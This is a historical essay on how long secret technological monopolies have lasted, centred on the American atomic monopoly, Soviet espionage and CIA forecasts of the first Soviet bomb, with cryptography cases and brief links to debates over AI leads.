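# How Long Secret Technological Monopolies Have Lasted, from the Atomic Bomb to Codebreaking

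## What counts as a secret monopoly and how its length is measured

Several times since 1940, one government has been the only one with a powerful technology and has tried to keep it that way. The United States alone had the atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. During the same war, British codebreakers read messages that the German armed forces thought nobody else could read. Such cases raise the question of how long one government or company usually remains the only holder of a powerful technology.

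People with long experience of secret work have disagreed about how long secrets last. The Defense Science Board (1970), a body of scientists that advises the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, told newspaper editors in 1948 that the belief that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts", citing wartime work on detecting submarines. *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook on the American secrecy system, quotes him.

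Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Much American policy assumes that a country that gets ahead in AI will stay ahead, because rivals cannot match its spending on data centres or buy the same chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the durable lead assumption. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems began to improve very rapidly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that the most capable systems will stay inside one or a few organisations, and suggests that a secret algorithm, or a government's classified data and tools, might provide the advantage.

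### What sets a secret monopoly apart

A secret monopoly is a period in which one state or agency alone has a capability and tries to keep others from learning of it or copying it. The holder may hide the capability itself or only the method behind it. After Hiroshima, it was public knowledge that the United States had an atomic bomb, but the American government still guarded the details of how to build one. If the holder shares the secret with an ally, the two count as one holder, because the secret is still kept from everyone else.

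A patent works in nearly the opposite way. The inventor publishes the method, and in return the law stops others from using it for a fixed term. But governments have sometimes used patents to keep inventions secret. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, the process that powers an atomic bomb, in 1933. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Toby Ord, 2022) recounts that he transferred his patent application to the British Navy so that it could stay secret.

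A secret monopoly ends once a rival has the same technology. A market lead is usually open, since competitors can buy the product and take it apart. The leader can stay ahead of rivals who know exactly how its product works if they lack the money, scale or experience to compete. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* separates the temporary gains of a first mover from advantages that reinforce themselves, and a summary published under the same title gives British machinery and American semiconductors as examples of commanding leads that eroded.

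Most military secrets are not monopolies. The date of an attack is secret, but any army can attack, and the date loses its value when the attack begins. *Security Classification of Information* treats such operational secrets separately from scientific and technical ones, which generally need protection for longer.

Making better use of a technology that both sides have is not a monopoly either. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (2017), a thesis Mark Brow wrote as a US Air Force officer, examines early-warning radar before the Battle of Britain. Britain and Germany both had radar, and Germany had the stronger scientific and industrial base and the earliest designs. Britain gained the advantage because it connected its radar stations to a system for commanding fighter aircraft.

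### Three periods

"How long did it last?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can be decades apart.

The exclusive period starts when the holder first has a working capability and ends when anyone else has an equivalent one. The secrecy period starts at the same moment and ends when the public learns that the holder has the capability. The useful period is the time when the capability gives its holder a practical advantage over a given rival.

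The exclusive period and the secrecy period can differ widely, as they did for public-key cryptography. This technique lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that intercepts and reads communications, worked it out in the early 1970s. Clifford Cocks set out a workable method in November 1973 in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. Three researchers at MIT reached essentially the same method in April 1977, so the exclusive period was a little over three years. GCHQ did not publicly claim the discovery until 1997, according to the US National Security Agency's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, so the secrecy period was about twenty-four years.

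The useful period is much harder to determine. James Ellis, who had the original idea, deliberately left specific applications out of his account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ never understood the significance of what it had found. If he is right, the discovery gave Britain little or no advantage, even while nobody else had it.

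The useful period can also outlast the exclusive one. A rival that has exploded one test device does not yet have weapons it can deliver, and its opponent may keep a large practical advantage for years. The useful period also depends on who the rival is. Brow argues that, for military technology in general, an advantage over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to gain and lasts longer than one over a competitor with similar laboratories and factories.

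American officials use a related term, "lead time", which *Security Classification of Information* defines as the period during which classified information about a weapon is kept from an adversary. It can differ from the exclusive period, which measures how long rivals lack the capability itself, because a rival with a full set of blueprints may still have to find the uranium and build the plant.

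### Where the clock starts and stops

The measured length of a monopoly also depends on which events mark its beginning and end. The atomic bomb monopoly could start with Szilard's idea in 1933, the discovery of fission in December 1938, or the first test in July 1945, so the choice of start can change its length by up to twelve years.

The end of a monopoly is just as hard to date. Ord gives 1952 for the first American fusion bomb and 1953 for the first Soviet one, a gap of one year. But he adds that the 1953 Soviet device drew most of its power from fission, and that the Soviet Union did not test a "true" fusion bomb until 1955, which would make the gap three years. For stealth aircraft, Brow considered ending the American advantage in March 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117. He settled on 2002, partly because a Washington think tank published its first papers that year on the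 defences that China and Russia were building. Those papers show that analysts were discussing the threat by then, but they are weak evidence of when the aircraft became easier to shoot down.

For each of the six cases below, the count starts when the technology first did what it was for: a bomb exploded, a codebreaker read a real message, a mathematician wrote down a method that others could carry out, or an aircraft flew and proved hard to detect. An idea or a plan is not enough. The exclusive period ends when someone else reaches the same stage, so a first test is compared with a first test and entry into service with entry into service. The size of a rival's stockpile affects only the useful period. The secrecy period lasts until the public knows, even if a rival has already learned the secret through spies. Where another starting point is also defensible, or the date is disputed, the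 length is best given as a range.

GCHQ's work shows why such a rule is needed. Ellis proved in January 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible, and the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly suggested the same possibility in June 1976. GCHQ was therefore more than six years ahead on the idea, but only a little over three years ahead on a method. Counting from Ellis's idea to the MIT method gives more than seven years, which measures neither lead because it compares an idea with a method.

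### How a monopoly ends

A secret monopoly can end in six ways.

In espionage, a rival obtains the holder's secrets through a planted spy or an insider who hands them over. Accidental leaks belong in the same category because they have much the same effect. *Security Classification of Information* models the chance that a secret reaches an adversary as proportional to the number of people who know it. For conversations that outsiders overhear, the chance also seems to depend on the square of that number, because each new project member gives all the others one more person to talk to.

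Independent rediscovery happens when a second party reaches the same result without access to the first party's work. How soon this happens depends heavily on what is already public. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of the neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission became public in January 1939. Within about a week of the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of it independently.

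Proof of feasibility is a rival's knowledge that something can be done, without knowing how. It can end a monopoly when it is followed by a crash programme, in which a government commits large amounts of money and many people to get the result as fast as possible. Ord explains that a government unsure whether a bomb is possible, or whether it would take years or decades, loses everything it has spent if the sum turns out to be too small. Once it knows that others have succeeded, it can commit the resources with far less fear of wasting them. The Defense Science Board thought this the hardest kind of secret to keep. It wrote that nobody had ever managed to hide the truly important discoveries, including the discovery that an atomic bomb could be made to work.

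A countermeasure cancels a technology's advantage without copying the technology. An army that suspects its cipher is broken can change it, and an air force facing aircraft that are hard to detect can build different radars. The holder may still be the only one with the capability, so a countermeasure can end the useful period without ending the exclusive period.

Disappearance of the target means that whatever the capability worked against is gone. The enemy may surrender, cease to exist as a state, or replace an old cipher machine for unrelated reasons. The capability is then no longer useful, even though no rival has copied it or tried to defeat it.

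Voluntary disclosure means that the holder chooses to publish. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, expected knowledge to leak out once his scientists dispersed after the war, so he commissioned a public account. This account, the Smyth Report, released a good deal of information and made clear that the rest was to stay secret. A holder can keep its lead after disclosure. The Defense Science Board believed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in those fields in 1946.

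These endings often overlap. A spy's report may convince a government that a weapon is feasible, and a leak may prompt a countermeasure. When several contributed, it is useful to ask which would have ended the monopoly alone and how much time the others saved the rival.

### The six cases

AI governance researchers have studied the years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb test as an analogy for the present, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) examines this practice. Ord calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. The Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and about half a million worked on it at some point.

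Two cases come from codebreaking, where the capability is reading someone else's messages. During the Second World War, the Allies read messages enciphered on Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine, while Germany could have changed the system at any time. Venona was an American project to decrypt Soviet cables sent years earlier. The Soviet Union could change its future practice but could not take back messages the Americans had already collected. Comparing the two cases helps show how much a monopoly depends on whether the target can still react.

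Public-key cryptography at GCHQ and differential cryptanalysis are mathematical ideas. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracking how that difference passes through the cipher. IBM and the NSA both knew of it before academic researchers published it, so it is the only one of the six cases in which a company shared the secret with a state.

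The last item on the list is stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials return very little radar signal to the sender. Other countries saw them used in the 1991 Gulf War, but a country that wanted its own still had to design, pay for and build them.

The six cases include monopolies based on ideas and monopolies based on factories, partly because of a claim that matters a good deal for AI. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that rivals were slow to copy earlier technologies because the physical requirements were hard to obtain, not because they lacked the underlying ideas. If that is right, a monopoly that rests on an idea should fall faster than one that rests on uranium plants or aircraft production lines.

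These six cases are a biased sample. In each, the holder is the United States, Britain, or the two together with their allies, so the list is weak evidence of how well closed states keep such secrets. All six have also become public, and leaving out monopolies that are still secret pushes the durations down. Historians may have overlooked monopolies that collapsed within months, which would push the durations up. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

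## How the Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly in four years

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 1,505 days, or four years and about six weeks. It began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project exploded a plutonium device in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The secrecy ended three weeks after Trinity, on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and President Truman announced what the weapon was.

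According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified American documents on the episode, Soviet leaders would have preferred to keep their test quiet because they feared that the news would push the United States to speed up its weapons work. Truman's announcement on 23 September probably stunned them. It also embarrassed American analysts, who had thought a Soviet test most likely in mid-1953.

### What a bomb needs

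An atomic bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons. Making that much takes an industry. The bomb also needs a design that pushes enough of the material together before the heat blows it apart. Either of two materials will work, but the hard part is different for each.

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate the two. Plants have to sort the atoms repeatedly by their very small difference in weight, which in the 1940s took enormous factories. Once a country has the uranium-235, the bomb is fairly simple. An explosive charge fires one lump of it down a barrel into another.

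Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor can make it from uranium-238. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them in the used fuel. With plutonium, the hard part is building the bomb. Reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, which tends to set off the chain reaction too early, and a gun-type bomb brings the plutonium together too slowly to prevent a fizzle. The Americans solved this with implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, while a small device at the centre, the initiator, releases neutrons at the right moment.

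Judging by the budget, most of the American work went into producing uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Ord puts total spending up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee took about 60% of the money, the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State 20%, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, only 4%. About two-thirds of the money went on construction.

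Spending is a poor guide to what was scarce, though. Ord separates "grind", which a government can buy, from "insight", which depends on a few very able people. All the scientific work cost about 8% of the budget, yet he thinks the implosion bomb would probably not have been ready in time without three particular experts, including the mathematician John von Neumann. The distinction matters a great deal for a rival with spies, because they can steal a bomb design, but even with a complete set of plans for Oak Ridge the rival would still have to build it.

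### What the spies delivered

Soviet physicists were working on chain reactions before they had any stolen documents. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian describes a series of papers that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton wrote between 1939 and 1941. In one of the last, which the war kept from publication, they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the secret memorandum that persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously. The Soviet work almost stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941.

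In the summer of 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible within a few years. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed a summary to Soviet intelligence in September, at about the time American scientists received the report through official channels. Moscow did nothing with it. The historian David Holloway's explanation is that the German army was advancing on the capital and that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that material this good was a trap.

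Stalin finally ordered a small research project in September 1942, after other reports had arrived. Soviet physicists had also noticed that the names of prominent colleagues were disappearing from American journals, a sign of secret work. Igor Kurchatov, who took charge of the project, read the MAUD report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. In 1943 he had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

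In March 1943 Igor Kurchatov learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium that could fuel a bomb, which changed the direction of the work. Soviet physicists had concluded in 1940 that a reactor needed enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Learning that the British and Americans were building reactors without enrichment was enough to make them look at uneven arrangements, and they found the right one, lumps of uranium set in a lattice, almost immediately.

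Soviet scientists could have read some of the science behind plutonium in a library. In 1940, American physicists reported in *Physical Review* that they had created neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. By Ord's account, Soviet scientists noticed the article only three years later, after spies had drawn their attention to plutonium.

At this stage most of the information came through Britain. According to another account from the Nuclear Museum, Soviet intelligence failed for several years to make contact with any of the American scientists it had first named. But Britain and the United States had partly merged their programmes, and one of the Soviet Union's best sources was among the British scientists who moved to Los Alamos.

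| Who | Position | What he supplied |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report, September 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | German physicist in the British programme; at Los Alamos from August 1944 | British research from 1941 on; probably the reactor and plutonium reports of March 1943; a very detailed account of the implosion bomb, which Moscow had by October 1945 |
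| Theodore Hall | Young American physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb and of plutonium purification, October 1944; later, methods of separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | The shaped explosives and the initiator, September 1945 |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge, recruited in the Soviet Union | Initiators, probably in 1945 |

The table follows Ord, with Hall's uranium reports taken from *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the spies and their effect on the Soviet programme. Some attributions remain uncertain, especially those of the March 1943 reports. The Soviets also had other sources, including Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada who handed over tiny samples of enriched uranium.

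The information from Los Alamos was valuable because Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment on. They knew in theory that it should work in a bomb, but according to Holloway, they learned only from Fuchs that it fissions spontaneously, which rules out the simple gun design. Kurchatov noted in 1944 that his most recent batch of stolen material came to about 3,000 pages, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000.

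### Why American secrecy failed

The Manhattan Project's main protection was compartmentation, which meant that each person learned only what their job required. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that the security system was meant to keep out German and Japanese spies, keep out spies from allies such as the Soviet Union, and prevent the project's own scientists, Congress and the public from seeing the whole project. The system failed to keep out Soviet spies but otherwise succeeded.

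Groves worried a good deal that Congress would cut off the project if it discovered the cost. He later said that his security staff had concentrated on careless talk rather than disloyal employees. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies. The project also needed nearly every good physicist it could get, including some who sympathised with the Soviet Union. Fewer than one employee in a thousand was a Soviet spy, but several of the spies worked close to the design. Compartmentalising information limits what a factory worker can reveal, but it is much less effective against a theoretical physicist like Fuchs, whom investigators identified only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables.

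Congress tightened the rules with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called Restricted Data. This covered information on weapons and fissile material from the moment anyone produced it, whether or not an official had stamped it secret. The Act also largely cut off Britain, the wartime partner. It came too late to keep the fission bomb design secret. Truman signed it in August 1946, the month Fuchs left Los Alamos, and by then the implosion design had been in Moscow for most of a year.

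By then the American government had also published the Smyth Report, the official account of the project that Groves had commissioned. It appeared within a week of Hiroshima and described how the project separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but did not mention implosion.

Reactor poisoning was one of the things Groves's staff meant to leave out of the Smyth Report. A running reactor produces a substance that absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down, and engineers who do not expect this may lose months finding the cause. The first printing mentioned the problem in one sentence, which censors removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the deletion, and learned both that the problem existed and that the Americans thought it worth hiding.

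Scholars disagree about how much the rest of the report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it helped relatively little, because spies had already supplied most of its contents and the Soviets could mainly use it to check what they had. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes at length, thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong. He describes the report as a primer in nuclear engineering for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the Soviet project drafted.

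The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from. He shared some of it with Khariton, who ran the bomb laboratory, but many of the scientists believed that another Soviet team was working on the same problems, or credited Kurchatov with remarkable intuition. This secrecy made stolen papers almost useless for training a large workforce, while a public American book could be given to anyone.

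### Uranium, reactors and a copied bomb

Before Hiroshima the Soviet project was still mostly laboratory work. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more people. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee on the bomb and a directorate to build and run the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, though the country had just lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, nearly five times as many as the Manhattan Project at its peak.

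About half of those 600,000 were searching for uranium or mining it, some 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Britain and the United States had tried to restrict its supply. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become the Soviet zone.

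The Soviet Union found enough uranium to start its programme in the German town of Neustadt, where Khariton and a colleague, searching the Soviet zone after the surrender, discovered about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. A graphite reactor of the American kind needed roughly 50 tonnes of uranium, and two years earlier the Soviet Union had possessed only a couple of tonnes. Kurchatov estimated that the find saved a year on his first reactor. In 1946 geologists located large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the German-Czech border, which supplied most of the early programme. Controlling the rich ore did not mean controlling uranium, as it had seemed to, because poor ore is plentiful for a government willing to pay for it.

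*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that poor ore made separating uranium-235 slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union but was good enough for breeding plutonium. The Anglo-American ore purchases therefore pushed the Soviet project towards plutonium, where the difficulty lay in designing the bomb. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had handed over that design. The same policy might have caused a longer delay for a rival without spies.

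Kurchatov's experimental reactor started up in December 1946, but the production plants ran into trouble. A fault closed the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised bombs in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they would miss the date. The first Soviet test came in 1949, two years behind schedule, though Washington was alarmed at how soon it came.

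Khariton and Kurchatov decided to copy the American implosion design for the bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly and had detailed information about it. Fuchs and Hall had described the design independently, which made an American deception less likely. This mattered a great deal because Khariton and Kurchatov had reason to think they might be killed if a test failed. The copy was probably not exact, since an exact one would have cost more.

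### How much time the spies saved

Ord reports that espionage is commonly estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and Burr also gives a year or two. If that is right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies, and the American monopoly would have lasted five to six years. Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without that intelligence, which would have made the monopoly five and a half to seven and a half years long.

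These figures are all historians' judgements, and none comes from a model of the Soviet programme. One difficulty is deciding what the Soviet Union would have lacked without its spies. Ord traces the two-year figure to the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on plutonium. Spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943, and without them the Soviet Union would have learned of it from American publicity in August 1945. But the Soviet project was tiny between those dates. Two years' warning for a laboratory of fifty people is worth much less than two years of a crash programme, so this argument alone probably overstates the time the spies saved.

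Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists could not trust what they received, so they checked it, repeated measurements and adapted the designs, and he thinks this may have used up any time they gained. He concedes that the documents removed a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that checking a working design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems right. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov, who was in the best position to know, told a senior party official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

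A better reason to suspect that the stolen design saved little time is that the delays after 1945 came from the plants that made plutonium. The implosion design reached Moscow in 1945, but the plutonium for a bomb was not ready until 1949. The theft shortened the programme only if Soviet designers, working alone, would have needed more than those four years.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* estimates that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. This is plausible, since it tested an implosion bomb of its own design in September 1951. The date is imperfect evidence, because the designers might have finished their own bomb sooner if they had not put a copy of the American one first, but they also learned a great deal from building and exploding the copy.

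The Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, although many Western soldiers and politicians regarded it as scientifically backward in 1945, as Peierls recalled in his review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books. Holloway argues that the spies' reports were useful because the scientists who read them were already good. Cairncross's summary, for example, would have meant little without physicists as able as Khariton to interpret it.

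Hiroshima probably mattered more to the Soviet bomb programme than any document. The Soviet leadership had held written evidence that a bomb was feasible since 1941, but it did nothing for about a year and then paid only for a modest laboratory. The evidence was also unreliable about cost. The MAUD report priced a uranium plant at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. After August 1945 Stalin no longer had to wonder whether the money would produce a weapon, and he had a rival who had used one. Because the proof and the fear arrived together, their effects can't be measured separately. Similarly, Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria did not act on it until Truman announced an American one early in 1950.

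Britain offers a rough comparison, because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of what the Soviet Union had to steal. Britain decided to build a bomb only in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Its knowledge did not make up for a later start and a smaller effort. Soviet physics and the shock of Hiroshima would very likely have ended the American monopoly by 1952 even without spies, whose reports alone had not led to a large Soviet programme by the summer of 1945.

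### A bomb without an arsenal

Goncharov and Ryabev (2001), in *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, call the 1949 test a major step towards nuclear parity, but parity was still a long way off. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. By then the United States had about 1,000 fission bombs. If the useful period is the time in which the United States would have had a large advantage in a war, it lasted at least four years after the exclusive period ended.

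The political advantage shrank sooner. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South, partly because he feared that the Americans would intervene, but in 1950 he agreed. Both Burr and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* count the Soviet bomb among his reasons, although he had almost no usable atomic weapons. If they are right, even the lower estimate of the time the spies saved matters, because without them the first Soviet test would have come after the invasion of June 1950. It is uncertain whether Stalin would have waited for the test.

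## Why American intelligence expected the first Soviet test in 1953

American officials expected the monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. From July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Its analysts repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it.

### Guesses and estimates

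In the autumn of 1945, guesses about how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb ranged from two years to twenty, as the historian Michael Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?* In September, General Groves told the War Department that it would take five years with a major effort, or seven to ten at a peacetime pace. He told the House of Representatives five to twenty years in October, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty, probably nearer twenty.

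Most other estimates were shorter. Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz worked through what a country would need and estimated five years, which meant 1951. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that the Russians might need only two years, but within six months he had raised this to as many as five. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime atomic laboratory in Chicago, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

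The official forecasts came mainly from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which combined the findings of all the American intelligence agencies. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces most of the forecasts in the table, and the rest come from declassified papers and a CIA analyst's memoir.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates, in a paper numbered ORE 3/1 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
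| 1 June 1947 | American nuclear analysts | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 "remotely possible" |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| 1 July 1949 | Joint committee of American agencies | As in July 1948, but mid-1951 at the earliest if Soviet reactors used only heavy water |
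| 24 August 1949 | CIA | As in July 1948 |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Mid-1953 most probable |

Steury remarks that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate with further analysis. In ORE 3/1, the analysts called such forecasting "at best educated guesswork" and gave a range of several years. The Soviet test came only four months before that range began. After two more years of work, the analysts gave a single most probable date that was almost four years too late.

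Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later Soviet test, and so were less accurate. Groves was one of the few who knew how much of the world's uranium the Allies had bought up. He was also an engineer, and thought the factories were the real secret of the bomb. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them able to solve the scientific problems. But Gordin does not credit the physicists with better reasoning, since uranium and industry did hold the Soviet programme back, as Groves had predicted. Groves had not allowed for Stalin's power to force a ruined country to pay for the bomb anyway.

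Gordin also blames vague forecasts. "Five years" might mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. The CIA was less vague. Its director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that the forecast was for the completion of the first bomb.

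### What the analysts had to go on

The CIA's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, but Soviet security made this impossible, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The United States had no agents there either. So the analysts counted what they could, such as uranium ore, equipment and factories, and used American experience to estimate when the first Soviet test would happen.

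In their June 1947 forecast, analysts judged that the Soviet Union had at best a very small experimental reactor, as the United States had in December 1942. The Americans had then needed about 31 months to reach the Trinity test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the earliest date the analysts considered possible for a Soviet test.

The American timetable from first reactor to first test was a remarkably good guide to the Soviet one, although Steury thinks it was a poor guide because it made no allowance for what the Soviets gained from published reports, spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work. The Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, as the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. The Soviet Union then took 978 days to reach its first test, and the United States had taken 957. If the analysts had known when the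 reactor started, their worst case would have been August 1949, the right month. The match was partly luck, since a long shutdown delayed the Soviet plutonium, but the method was sound enough.

The analysts did not believe their worst case, mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore there. The best ore elsewhere was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often held only 1 or 2%. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Ural Mountains that Soviet miners were already working.

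In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that the earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. He raised the forecast of the Soviet stockpile to at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or at most 50 if it came in 1950. But he did not change the estimated date of the first bomb.

A shortage of ore would limit the size of an arsenal more than it would delay a first bomb. The analysts assumed that a reactor would make 200 to 400 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium, so the few kilograms in one bomb would take a few tens of tons. They estimated that filling two American-type reactors would take another 200 tons. By their own figures, the Soviet Union had that much uranium in 1947.

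Trade restrictions added to the analysts' confidence. From April 1946 the United States blocked exports of equipment that a uranium plant might use, including vacuum pumps ordered by the Soviet trading company in New York. In March 1948 the analysts wrote that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the forecasts moved later, towards 1953. Lowenhaupt was unsure whether the controls had slowed the Soviet programme at all, but was certain they had pushed Soviet and East European factories to make a wider range of goods themselves.

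### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against a uranium shortage came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the works told the Americans that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January other reports had confirmed this and put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons a month of very pure, distilled calcium.

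When heated with uranium fluoride, calcium combines with the fluorine and leaves molten uranium metal, which reactors of that time used as fuel. Ordinary calcium contains traces of boron and other elements that absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor, so it has to be distilled first. The Americans knew this from their own programme, although they normally used magnesium because it was cheaper.

Lowenhaupt and his colleagues looked for another use that could explain so much calcium. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of a less pure kind for radio tubes. American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for all non-atomic purposes, so the Soviet order was at least 70 times as large as that. Steury, relying on Lowenhaupt's memoirs, gives 3 to 5 tons as total American production, but Lowenhaupt's figure excludes what the American atomic programme bought. The correction makes little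 difference, because no ordinary industry needed calcium that pure in such amounts.

The analysts also traced the calcium to Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where Nikolaus Riehl, whose team had made uranium metal for the German wartime project, was now working. A German physicist who had turned down a job there told the US Army that Riehl was processing uranium on a production scale. In the summer of 1947 an agent at Bitterfeld supplied the papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, and by the end of the year an American laboratory had found that samples of the calcium were pure enough for reactors. From 1948 a British agent supplied shipment figures box by box.

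Each ton of calcium is enough to make a little over two tons of uranium. The analysts calculated from the plants that the Bitterfeld engineers had designed for the Soviet Union that Soviet factories could eventually make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. That figure was a planned capacity, so it was little evidence of how much the Soviet Union was making at the time.

In the report of 1 June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that the known Soviet ore could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the programme was going badly. Their ore figure was an estimate from old surveys, and they used it to reject the calcium evidence, which was a reason to think the estimate was too low.

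The analysts never resolved the conflict between the calcium figures and the ore estimate. By mid-1949 the Soviet stock of distilled calcium had reached 680 tons, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed 850 tons of uranium as probable and 1,320 as possible. For the mid-1949 forecast, the analysts assumed one large reactor instead of two.

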